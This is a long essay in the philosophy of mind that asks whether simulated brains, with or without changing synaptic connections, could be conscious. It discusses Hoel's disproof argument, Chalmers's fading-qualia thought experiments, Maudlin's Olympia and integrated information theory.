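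This would support the most demanding form of the objection, in which connections must be changing during an experience. However, the proof does not establish which property must be present. It could be the ability to learn, which the woman keeps even during a second when she learns nothing. The static network could pass for her only if the test stopped at the end of that second, because if the experimenter then taught her a word, she would remember it and the network would not. So even if everything else in the argument works, it shows only that a conscious system must be able to learn. Evidence, including from amnesia, is a better way to settle whether people can have experiences while they learn nothing.

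### Is a fixed-connection simulation static?

In Definition 5.3, Hoel calls a system static if the same input at different times cannot produce different outputs, leaving aside randomness and internal changes that inputs do not cause. These exceptions are sensible, since a clock gives a different answer every minute but does not learn. A replay's outputs also change from moment to moment, but no input causes the changes, so a replay is static too.

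A recurrent network with fixed weights is a different matter. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, a reply to Kleiner and Hoel, gives the usual equations for one:

h(t) = σ(W₁·h(t − 1) + W₂·x(t))

o(t) = W₃·h(t)

Here x is the input, o is the output, h is the activity of the internal units and σ is their response curve. The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ never change. In the simplest case there is one internal unit, all three weights are 1, and σ leaves positive numbers as they are. If the unit starts at 0, three successive inputs of 1 produce outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The same input gives different outputs because of earlier inputs, so by Definition 5.3 the network is not static.

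The same is true of the fixed network that learned to respond to a bell. A brain simulation with fixed connections isn't static either, because it has a vast number of loops and what it has just heard affects how it answers the next question. Hoel even gives "changes to internal memory" as an example of how a substitute might really learn, and he doesn't say the memory has to be in the weights.

A system can also change its weights and still be static. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares ways to keep language models up to date, includes a method called in-place test-time training. This method adjusts some of a model's weights for each input and resets them before the next one, so if an input is repeated, the model will make the same adjustment and produce the same output.

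| System | Do its weights change in use? | Is it static by Definition 5.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network with fixed weights | No | Yes |
| Language model that rereads the whole conversation each time | No | Yes, if the conversation counts as its input |
| Language model that adjusts its weights for each input, then resets them | Yes | Yes, if each input counts as a whole |
| Fixed-connection simulation with loops | No | No |
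| Plastic simulation | Yes | No |

Whether a network is static depends partly on what counts as one input. When Hoel describes unfolding, he calls recurrent networks static, which makes sense if the input is a complete sequence and the network always starts from the same state. But a plastic network that follows an exact rule would also be static by that standard, since the same sequence from the same starting state would always produce the same outputs. If each moment's input counts separately, neither kind of network is static.

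The two still differ if all activity stops for a while, since only the plastic network keeps its memories. But losing memories between periods of activity is no reason to think that a fixed simulation lacks experience while it is active.

It is also hard to say which memory is external. The software that runs a language model usually saves the results it has calculated for earlier words, so that it needs to process only the new ones. If these saved results count as part of the system, the new message is the only input, and the system is not static. Hoel's proof would then apply to a language model that reprocesses the whole conversation but not to the same model when it uses saved results. This would be a strange distinction, because the model gives the same probabilities either way, apart from rounding errors.

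Hoel mentions a stricter idea that might exclude such cases. Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation that is inseparable from the hardware that runs it. By analogy, "mortal learning" would change a system without writing anything to a separate memory and reading it back. But an ordinary computer running a plastic simulation stores the simulated weights as numbers in a separate memory and reads them back, just as it does with the simulated activity. Requiring mortal learning would exclude both plastic and fixed-connection simulations, so the objection would no longer be about whether the connections change.

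Unless Hoel adopts this stricter idea, his reasoning favours systems whose past affects how they respond. Changing connections can produce that effect, and so can activity in loops. The objector can use Hoel's argument against a feedforward network or a lookup table with no memory, but the original objection was about simulated brains.

### What the critics dispute

*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, the second of two blog posts by the same critic, disputes the assumption that consciousness must have a falsifiable, non-trivial theory. Hoel had told the critic that he was not treating consciousness as uniquely mysterious, since computation, representation and causation are not directly observable either. The critic replies that computation has no falsifiable, non-trivial theory of the kind Hoel demands, yet nobody concludes from this that language models do not compute.

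The post also gives the example of medieval scientists who agree to identify water by its appearance. If someone shows them pure ethanol, which looks like water but also contains carbon, they should conclude that appearance is a poor test for water, not that water isn't made of hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, a lookup table that talks about its feelings may show that talk is a poor test of consciousness, and a theory that implies the table is unconscious may be right.

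## The functionalist answer: a simulation can include changing connections

Hoel's argument counts at most against systems whose past does not affect how they respond, and a brain simulation doesn't have to be one of them. Functionalists can answer the objection from plasticity more directly by including the changes in the simulation. Physical processes change the connections in a brain. If scientists know the rule a process follows, a computer can calculate its effects just as it calculates firing, so signals in the simulated brain no longer follow fixed routes.

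A program could simulate changing connections by repeating three steps for every millisecond of simulated time. First, it uses the current weights to work out which neurons fire. It then adjusts each weight based on this firing, using a rule such as Hebb's. Finally, it deletes connections that have become too weak and adds new ones.

Even the growth of synapses can follow a simple rule. In a 2013 model by Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen, a neuron grows sites where new synapses can form when its activity falls below a target level, and loses some when it is too active. The program then pairs up free sites on different neurons, partly at random. The model reproduced how the visual cortex reorganises after damage to part of the retina.

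Some changes in real synapses may be random. A program can imitate these by drawing changes of the right size and frequency from a random source. A digital computer also rounds its numbers, and small errors can grow until the simulation behaves differently from the person it copies. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) that brains are noisy, so mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place. The simulation would do something the person might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

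If this is right, the objection applies only to simulations that leave out plasticity. Functionalists can agree that a copy of a brain with fixed connections lacks something, since it cannot learn everything the brain can. An objector could reply that changing numbers in a computer's memory is not real plasticity. But simulated firing also consists of changing numbers, so this reply is an objection to simulation in general.

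### Letting the citizens change their lists

The China brain needs only a small amendment to include changing connections. Suppose that each citizen keeps a score for everyone who calls them, and phones the people on their own list whenever the scores of those who have just called add up to at least 1. Wei has given Mei 0.7 and Chen 0.4. A call from Mei alone has no effect, but if Mei and Chen call together, the total is 1.1 and Wei phones the people on his list. Under a new rule, he adds 0.1 to a caller's score whenever that person's call has helped to trigger his own calls. After three joint calls, Mei's score is 1, and from then on a call from her alone is enough.

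Other rules can remove and add connections. Every score shrinks slightly each day, and when one reaches zero, Wei tells that person to stop calling. If his phone stays quiet for too long, he asks a neighbour to add him to their list. Nobody has to decide in advance who will call whom later.

Hardly anyone who thought the original China brain was mindless will change their mind because people can now edit their lists, which suggests that the fixed lists were not the main reason for the doubt. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, answers the remaining doubt with a point Block had conceded, that a brain seems no likelier than the China brain to have experiences. This weakens the intuition against the China brain but gives no reason to think it is conscious.

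### When does something run a computation?

Functionalists say that the citizens, or a computer, could have the same organisation as a brain. This claim would be trivial if everything had every organisation. John Searle argued that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object runs every simple program. He took the states that an object passes through between, say, 12:00 and 12:10, and labelled them with the program's states in the right order. If the object is never in exactly the same state twice, no state gets two different labels.

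Chalmers replies that running a program takes more than labels. In his account, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Like Block's machine table, the rules of a simple machine give a new state, S′, and an output, O′, for each state, S, and input, I:

(S, I) → (S′, O′)

To implement the machine, a physical system must have states, inputs and outputs that correspond to the machine's, and these must follow every one of the machine's rules. For a rule that takes the machine from state S to state S′ on input I, this means that if the system were in the state corresponding to S and received the input corresponding to I, it would reliably move to the state corresponding to S′ and produce the right output.

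The rules must hold even for situations that never arise. Block's Coke machine must be set up to produce a Coke if it gets a second nickel, whether or not anybody inserts one. Putnam's labels record only what happened in those ten minutes, and nothing ensures that the object would have followed the program if it had started in a different state.

This reply is not quite enough for machines without inputs. In a later paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers showed that a device with little more than a clock and a dial can satisfy all the rules of any such machine. He concluded that such machines are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states is a single label with no parts.

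He therefore describes the state of a complex system as a list, with an entry for each part:

[S¹, S², S³, …]

Each entry in the list normally corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and a rule determines how that entry depends on the other entries and the inputs. A list of 1,000 entries with ten possible values each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The system has to respond correctly to all of them, which a wall would do only by an extraordinary coincidence.

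Chalmers does not discuss changing synapses, but his account can include them by giving each synapse its own entry. For two neurons, A and B, the list would be:

[activity of A, activity of B, strength from A to B, strength from B to A]

One rule determines how neuron A's activity depends on neuron B's activity and the strength of the connection between them. Another determines how that strength changes with the activity of both neurons. Described this way, a change in a connection is one kind of change in the system's state. An objector who thinks it is something more has to explain what this description leaves out.

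Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology, and describes it as a "dynamic topology", in contrast to the static layout of a network. He also counts learning, like belief and perception, as a mental property that depends on causal roles. Edelman objects that individual brains vary too much to be Turing machines. Chalmers replies that a computational description can go down to individual neurons and can differ between people.

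None of this shows that experience depends only on causal topology. The right causal pattern doesn't make a simulated hurricane a real one, because a hurricane needs wind and air. Chalmers thinks the right causal pattern is enough for a mind, while Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. Chalmers supports his view with two thought experiments about replacing neurons.

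### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers imagines a man watching a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd and has a headache. Suppose that a system with exactly the same organisation but made of silicon chips, which Chalmers calls Robot, would experience nothing. Surgeons could turn the man into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons would have.

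If the man's experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have removed all of it, and the surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this hardly credible, so he considers gradual fading. Halfway through the replacement, a person Chalmers calls Joe might see a tepid pink where the man saw bright red, and feel only a twinge instead of a headache. But Joe's brain still works as the man's did, so he says that the uniforms are bright red and, as far as his thinking goes, judges that they are. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience has not faded at all.

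Searle imagined a patient who realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this new belief, because all its parts interact as they did before.

The second argument tries to show that the replacement would not even alter the experience. Suppose that the man sees red where Robot would see blue. The series of replacements must then include two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeons can install the silicon version of that tenth in the man's head as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Each flip of the switch changes his experience from red to blue or back, so the colours "dance" before him. Yet he never notices, even when he pays close attention, because the two circuits affect the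 rest of his brain in the same way.

Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. He says there would be no point in performing the switch experiment, because the man would certainly report no change. A sceptic could object that if the man would give the same report whatever he experienced, his report is poor evidence that his experience stayed the same. Chalmers relies instead on how strange it would be for a rational person's judgments to stop matching his experience.

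In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen tries to answer the first argument without accepting that Joe's experience fades. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure. If so, there may be no stage at which someone clearly has a dim experience and mistakes it for a vivid one. The dancing qualia argument needs a separate reply.

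Chalmers adds that if material details affected experience, our experience of colour might already be shifting, because the molecules in our brains change all the time. This suggests how functionalists can decide which changes at synapses matter. A simulation can ignore the replacement of a worn-out protein with an identical one, because the synapse works as before. But when a synapse strengthens, it has a greater effect on the next neuron, and a complete simulation has to include that change.

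### A chip that cannot grow new synapses

The chips in these arguments do everything the neurons would do, even in situations that may never arise. Chalmers compares systems in enough detail to determine their behavioural dispositions, meaning how they would behave in any situation. For example, a woman might be disposed to recall a name next month if she heard it today.

Suppose her surgeons use a simpler chip. It fires exactly as the neuron would at the moment and adjusts its existing synapses normally, but it can't grow new ones. If remembering a name for a month depends on new synapses, a brain made of these chips has different dispositions from the original. Chalmers's principle that a functional duplicate of a conscious system is conscious then doesn't apply to it. But the principle doesn't imply that anything short of a duplicate is unconscious.

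The reasoning behind the principle still applies for a while. New synapses take about an hour or more to form, so if the surgeons include any that are already forming, the chips will fire as her neurons would have for at least the next few minutes. In those minutes she would describe the room, remember what somebody had just told her and complain about her headache as usual. If her experience had faded, she would be in Joe's position.

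The surgeons could also install a switch and alternate every second between a circuit that can grow synapses and one that cannot. A second is too short for the difference to affect her brain's activity, so she could not notice if her experience came and went with the switch. Chalmers would find this just as implausible as her experience changing between red and blue without her noticing.

In an online discussion of neuron replacement, one commenter argued that a chip like this would preserve consciousness at first but run into problems in the long term. A functionalist could reasonably hold this view, because the chip starts as a good copy and becomes a worse one as the original would have changed. The problems would begin sooner, within a fraction of a second, if the chip also lacked short-term plasticity, because a burst of pulses would then have the wrong effects. Leaving out other cells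 that influence neurons could also make the copy less accurate. Chalmers says that if glial cells, which support neurons, play a real part in the brain's organisation, the surgeons must replace them too.

This position assumes that an ability the woman isn't using makes no difference to her present experience. A stricter functionalist could say that the unused ability to grow synapses is part of her organisation, so removing it might change her experience immediately. Thought experiments about recordings also raise the question of whether unused abilities can affect experience.

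### Playing a brain back

Functionalists usually deny that a recording of a brain would be conscious, even though they think a simulation could be. A simulation can respond to new input, as a chess program can respond to a new move, but a recording can only repeat what happened, like a film of a chess champion's game.

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* is an early story about a replayed brain. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can produce any pattern of firing. As Maudlin (1989) recounts in *Computation and Consciousness*, the scientists later spread the brain out, cut the connections between its neurons and give each neuron an "impulse cartridge" that makes it fire at the right time. Eventually they scatter the neurons across the universe. If experience depended only on which neurons fire and when, the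 man would still be having enjoyable experiences.

Maudlin thinks that a computationalist, who holds that running the right program is enough for consciousness, can easily reject this conclusion. Before the scientists cut the connections, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. Once B has a cartridge, it fires regardless of what A does, so the neurons no longer run the brain's program. Maudlin adds that a functionalist identifies a neuron by its role in the network, and the scattered neurons have no roles.

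In 2022 Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, updated the story with extensions of methods that neuroscientists already use. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while the experimenters record every pulse in her brain. They then play the recording back into the same neurons and ask whether she sees green again. They do this in three stages:

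1. Electrodes control the voltage of every neuron, so that each fires exactly as before and signals from other neurons make no difference. The woman's finger presses the button again.
2. Light blocks the receptors at every synapse, which disconnects the neurons from one another. The electrodes still make them fire on time.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and carry on the replay in both parts of the brain. They could repeat this until only separate neurons remained.

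Nobody could do this now. The largest system that Gidon and colleagues mention had 65,536 recording channels, far too few for a human brain. They use the experiment to find out what each theory implies. If pulses alone cause consciousness, the woman sees green at every stage, and so would a brain scattered across the world. Integrated information theory implies that she loses consciousness at the first stage, when the neurons stop influencing one another. If consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field, as some theories hold, there is no reason to expect a change until the third stage, when surgery alters the field.

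Gidon and colleagues think that some functionalist theories could allow the replayed brain to be conscious, because the replay reproduces the patterns of activity those theories describe. But on Chalmers's account, the forced neurons don't have the original brain's organisation, because they wouldn't respond to changes in their neighbours. A functionalist who accepts his account should say that the principle gives no reason to think the woman sees anything at the first stage.

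The first two stages also separate plasticity from causation. When the electrodes force two connected neurons to fire in their original order, the sending neuron still releases transmitter, and the synapse between them could still strengthen. The connections in the woman's brain would then change without affecting what any neuron did next. Once light blocks the receptors, most of this strengthening should stop too. Someone who thinks changing connections are enough for experience would therefore have reason to say that she sees green until the second stage. If the experience seems instead to stop at the first stage, then plasticity matters only if it affects how neurons influence one another. A fixed-connection simulation is the reverse case, because its neurons influence one another through connections that do not change.

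Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should differ from the heart, which would still pump blood if the activity of every muscle cell were replayed. A functionalist can answer that pumping blood is an effect on something else. The replayed brain can still have such an effect too, by moving a finger, but it is less obvious that seeing green is an effect of this kind.

One suggestion is that visual implants might eventually provide some evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see spots of light. If consciousness requires neurons to influence one another, adding electrodes may start to make a person's vision worse once the implant controls enough of the brain.

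### Can machinery that does nothing matter?

The functionalist reply to Zuboff relies on what neurons would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin used this reliance against computationalism. He imagined a machine, Klara, running a program that, according to the computationalist, produces a toothache when it operates on a particular tape. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin arranges the troughs in the order Klara uses them in this run. If Klara uses the same trough twice, he places a second trough further along and connects the two with a pipe.

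A much simpler machine, Olympia, can now make the same changes to the tape. Its arm moves along the row, filling some troughs and emptying others. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it is hardly computing anything. Maudlin therefore adds a float to each trough and attaches it by a chain to a stationary copy of Klara. If a trough contained the wrong amount of water, its float would move and start the copy, which would finish the computation correctly.

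Olympia now responds correctly to every possible tape, so by the usual definition it runs the whole program. But on the expected tape, the floats, chains and copies all stay still. A computationalist has to say that the arm alone has no toothache, but that Olympia has one when the idle machinery is attached. Maudlin thinks this is impossible, because an experience depends on the physical activity at the time, which is the same in both cases.

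Smaller changes make the problem clearer. Somebody could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each stationary copy, so that the copy would jam if it ever started. The metal touches nothing, but because of it Olympia no longer runs the program, so the toothache should disappear. If the chains slowly rusted instead, the toothache should stop on the day they became too weak to start a copy, even though nothing pulls them.

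Maudlin also imagines a human case in which researchers record exactly the same firing in a person's brain on two occasions. Between the recordings, somebody cuts a synapse that played no part in the firing either time. A computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious only on the first occasion, which Maudlin thinks contradicts everything known about brains.

Anyone who thinks consciousness requires an ability to change connections, even an unused one, faces the same problem. An unused rule for changing weights would have to determine whether there is any experience, just as Olympia's idle machinery is supposed to.

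Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses Chalmers's method of gradual replacement to argue against him. Suppose a robot receives a known series of inputs, and an engineer removes, one by one, the states it will not enter during the series. The robot still goes through the same states and behaves the same way. If its experience faded as the unused states were removed, it would be wrong about its experience in the same way as Joe. Bishop concludes that states a system never enters cannot affect what it experiences.

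Some philosophers accept that unused parts matter. The talk *counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* concludes that, if computationalism is true, researchers looking for what accompanies an experience in the brain must consider the brain's dispositions as well as its current activity. In a discussion of *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, the philosopher Derek Shiller points out that an idle neuron is still there, so removing it is a physical change even if the activity stays the same. But this doesn't explain why that change should remove a toothache.

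Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* defends computationalism differently, arguing that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually performs. Klara and Olympia may both follow the program's rules in the broad sense that they would give the right result for any tape. But on this run, Klara works out each step while Olympia only moves an arm. If experience depends on the computations a machine performs, the two machines can differ in experience even though both satisfy the same rules.

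Maudlin himself allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious. He prefers a kind of functionalism that considers the causes actually at work in a system. This seems the better choice for functionalists, because it still distinguishes a simulation from a recording, without appealing to inactive machinery. In a simulation, one neuron's activity helps cause another's, while in the replay, electrodes cause each neuron's activity.

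Functionalists can answer the objection from plasticity without deciding whether unused abilities matter to experience. If only active causes matter, a fixed simulation and a plastic one will have the same experience as long as their activity and its causes are the same. If unused abilities also matter, a plastic simulation can have the living brain's abilities to change, including those it is not using. Either way, a simulation that includes plasticity has the kind of organisation the objector says is missing.

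### What existing simulations include

Simulations of changing connections already exist, though simulations built from the most complete maps of a brain's wiring have mostly used fixed weights. In 2008, Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman simulated a million neurons from the cortex and the thalamus, a region that communicates with it. The nearly half a billion synapses in their simulation changed according to short-term and Hebbian rules. The following year, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation as large as a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion much simpler neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses that could change through learning. The neuroscientist Henry Markram publicly called IBM's claim a scam because the simulated neurons were so unrealistic.

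Markram's own Blue Brain project modelled a small piece of rat cortex in much more detail. The version it published in 2015 had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and included short-term plasticity. András Ecker and colleagues later added long-term plasticity to a larger version. When they repeatedly stimulated the network, only a small share of the synapses changed noticeably.

In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung credited both Markram and Modha with including changes in synapse strength in their simulations. He wrote that a simulation also needs synapses that appear and disappear, branches that grow and retract, and neurons that die and are replaced. Without change, a simulated person could not store new memories or learn new skills. Seung thought these changes could be modeled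 but expected the work to take many years.

A newer approach starts from a connectome, a map of all the connections in a nervous system. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of an adult fruit fly to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They based the weight of each connection on the number of synapses in it and kept the weights fixed throughout the simulation. They used the sending neuron's likely transmitter to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. Stimulating the simulated neurons that detect sugar activated many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

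Later projects used this model without adding plasticity. In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues ran a version on 12 Loihi 2 chips, which Intel designed to work somewhat like networks of neurons. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated fly's body, so that activity in the simulated brain could help drive the body's movements.

Also in 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took roughly 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Each neuron was divided into many electrical compartments, but the model did not include learning at its synapses.

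| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Do the connections change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) | 1 million | Nearly 500 million | Strengths change |
| Modha's team (2009) | 1.6 billion | Almost 9 trillion | Strengths change |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | Strengths change briefly, and lastingly in a later, larger version |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly (2024) | More than 125,000 | About 50 million | No |
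| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | About 9 million | 26 billion | No |

Researchers leave plasticity out partly because a connectome lacks the information needed to simulate it. To make a connectome, they usually preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them. The pictures show which neurons were connected and roughly how large each synapse was, but not how each synapse would have changed with further experience. Researchers have to measure that in living tissue. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, therefore treats recording living neurons as a separate task from mapping their connections and building a simulation.

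The objector's description of a simulated brain is still accurate for the fly. A real fly that receives an electric shock while smelling an odour learns to avoid that odour, largely because synapses in a region called the mushroom body weaken. Shiu's model includes the neurons of the mushroom body but no rule for weakening their synapses, so simulating repeated shocks would cause no lasting change in its connections. Other researchers have built smaller models of the mushroom body that include such a rule, and someone could in principle combine the two.

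## Views on which physical structure or living tissue matters

Adding plasticity to a simulation answers the objection as stated, but many people who doubt that a simulation could be conscious would still doubt it. Some think consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts connect, which stays the same whatever program the machine runs. Others think it depends on living tissue, or on something living tissue does that a program can only represent.

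These views differ in what they rule out. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to conscious digital machines into three degrees of force. At degree 1, consciousness depends on something instead of or in addition to computation, but a digital machine might still be conscious. At degree 2, practical obstacles make a conscious digital machine unlikely. At degree 3, such a machine is impossible.

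### How integrated information theory works

Giulio Tononi, who worked with Edelman on the dynamic core, later developed integrated information theory (IIT). He starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as being a single whole, and looks for physical systems with matching features. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) conclude that a conscious system's parts must affect one another in a way that makes the whole more than a collection of separate pieces. They hold that the structure of these causal links accounts for everything about the experience.

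Two units, A and B, can illustrate what IIT counts as one system. Each unit is on or off, and at every step it copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off now, A will be off and B will be on next. If the connection from A to B is cut and B receives random signals instead, B's next state is random, so the pair's present state no longer determines its next one. If each unit had copied only itself, there would have been no connection between them to cut. IIT therefore treats units that copy each other as one system and units that copy only themselves as two.

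A system with more units can be cut in many places. The theory uses the cut that makes the least difference, because a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. It also measures how far the system's earlier state can be inferred from its present one. Φ (phi), the sum of the causal links among all the parts and combinations of parts, is supposed to measure how much consciousness the system has.

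Inactive parts count too. B is off in the example, but it could have been on, and it will respond to A at the next step. If somebody jammed B in the off position, the pair would look the same for a moment, but B could no longer respond and the two would stop being one system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) likewise predicts that mostly silent neurons can contribute to an experience, but inactivated neurons cannot. IIT thus implies that a part that does nothing can make a difference to experience, which is the kind of result Maudlin thought absurd.

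The strength of a connection matters for a similar reason. If B copied A correctly only three times out of four, A's state would predict B's next state less reliably, even during a run in which B happened to copy A every time. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* therefore predicts that changing the connections in the relevant parts of the brain will change a person's experience even if the activity stays the same.

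In Tononi and Boly's view, plasticity matters because learning changes which experiences a brain can have. But the experience at any moment depends on what the connections are like then, not on whether they are changing. They summarize this as "being is not happening". O'Reilly-Shah holds nearly the opposite view, identifying experience with a continuing process of change.

### A grid that never changes

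The clearest evidence that IIT does not require plasticity comes from a dispute over whether a very simple circuit could be conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory for giving huge values of Φ to circuits that nobody would think had minds, such as one that decodes a Reed-Solomon code, a standard way of correcting errors in stored data.

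Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler case, a flat square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate with two inputs switches on when exactly one of them is on. Aaronson estimates that a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a million gates would score about 1,000. Cutting that grid in half would sever about 1,000 connections, while cutting a line of a million gates in half would sever only one. The line therefore has a tiny Φ however long it is, and according to IIT the grid is conscious but the line is not.

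The grid learns nothing and its connections never change. Tononi adds that the causal relationships that matter hold "whether the elements are on or off", so the gates may not need to be active. Few theories are less favourable than his to the claim that consciousness needs changing connections.

Tononi tried to make the idea that a grid of gates could be conscious easier to accept by asking people to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty but includes a vast number of relations, since every point is to the left or right of others and nearer to some than to the rest. He thinks the causal links in a grid have the same structure. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, though IIT denies experience to a line of gates. He compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice, which anyone would take as proof that it was faulty.

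Tononi also appealed to the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. Removing it hardly affects consciousness, and IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson pointed out that Tononi was relying on the common opinion that the cerebellum is unconscious, after asking people to ignore common opinion about the grid. The cases differ a little, since people who lose their cerebellum can say that their experience is much the same. But if the cerebellum had a separate consciousness, nobody would report losing it, so Aaronson's criticism stands.

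### Why a simulation need not share the experience

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a computer that simulates a system with a high Φ. The system, called PQRS, has four units that affect one another through loops. Each unit is either on or off, so PQRS has 16 possible states, and a list of which state follows each one would describe everything it does. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so it can follow a description of PQRS step by step, and the same hardware could simulate something else if given new instructions.

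The computer in the example has 117 units and always produces the same output as PQRS. Yet its Φ is less than 6 ibits (IIT's unit), compared with 391.25 ibits for PQRS, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026).

The reason is that PQRS is wired so that its units act on one another directly. In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches numbers from memory, calculates new ones and stores them, so the numbers that represent P and Q never act on each other. The machine breaks up causally into many small systems, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this happens whatever software the computer runs.

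Could groups of the computer's parts count as larger units that behave like P, Q, R and S? IIT allows grouping, since a neuron is itself a group of smaller parts. But Tononi and Boly require each group to be integrated in its own right, because otherwise a theorist could make a unified system out of pieces that have no unity. Campero and colleagues, who mention that Chalmers publicly raised a similar question, answer that Φ remains low at every level of description because the simulated parts affect one another only through components such as the serial processor.

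Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Adding plasticity would not change this, because changing a weight only changes a number in memory and leaves the hardware's wiring the same. They say a group of individuals is not conscious either, so on their view the China brain has no experiences, whether or not the citizens may edit their lists.

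Campero and colleagues classify IIT's objection as degree 3. The objection applies to conventional digital hardware, not to everything artificial. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain.

Functionalists have a good reply to the example of PQRS. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer shares PQRS's behaviour but not its method, so someone like Chalmers, who compares systems part by part, doesn't have to say that they have the same experiences. The real disagreement is about a simulation that keeps an entry for every neuron and calculates how each affects the others. Chalmers thinks this organisation is enough for experience, even if one processor updates all the entries in turn, while IIT implies that it is not.

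Kanai and Ma argue that IIT's preference for hardware components is itself a choice that somebody outside the system makes. Tononi and Boly could answer that IIT uses whichever of all possible grains has the most integration. But that rule is one of IIT's own principles, so it will not persuade a functionalist who doubts the theory. IIT is also a main target of the unfolding argument, because systems that differ in consciousness according to IIT can give identical reports.

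### Causal powers and living bodies

Searle firmly rejected both functionalism and IIT. In an exchange with Koch and Tononi in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the information in an unconscious system, such as his computer, exists only relative to an observer who attributes it. His own view, biological naturalism, is that brains produce consciousness through their particular causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. A simulated stomach can't digest food because it contains no acid or enzymes.

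In 1980 Searle considered a machine that copies a Chinese speaker's neurons with water pipes, while the man from his Chinese room opens and closes the valves. He argued that the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states. If the pipes widened with use, they would reproduce plasticity too, but Searle could make the same objection. He gave changing synapses no special importance and left neuroscientists to discover which causal powers matter.

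Functionalists usually reply that simulation preserves only some properties. A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated hurricane has no wind. Searle's comparison with digestion assumes that consciousness is more like a hurricane than like addition, which is the point in dispute. Campero and colleagues do not assign a degree to his Chinese room argument, because it could be directed against one kind of program or against all of them.

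Anil Seth is more specific about what life contributes. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he draws on his "beast machine" theory to address whether AI could be conscious as well as intelligent. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, explain that a brain has to predict the condition of its own body, such as its heart rate and blood sugar, to keep that body alive. On Seth's theory, people experience these predictions as feelings, including moods, pain and pleasure, and other conscious experience rests on this constant effort to survive.

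Plasticity presumably helps a brain regulate its body, but so do hormones and reflexes, and the theory does not single out changing connections. A simulation that learned would still have nothing to keep alive. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) criticises IIT on similar grounds, arguing that causal power needs a physical substrate that sustains it against dissipation.

A functionalist can reply that regulating a body is also a matter of causal organisation. Chandaria and colleagues classify Seth's theory as functionalist in a broad sense, because something clearly non-biological might perform the same functions. A robot that manages its own temperature and battery already regulates its body to a small degree.

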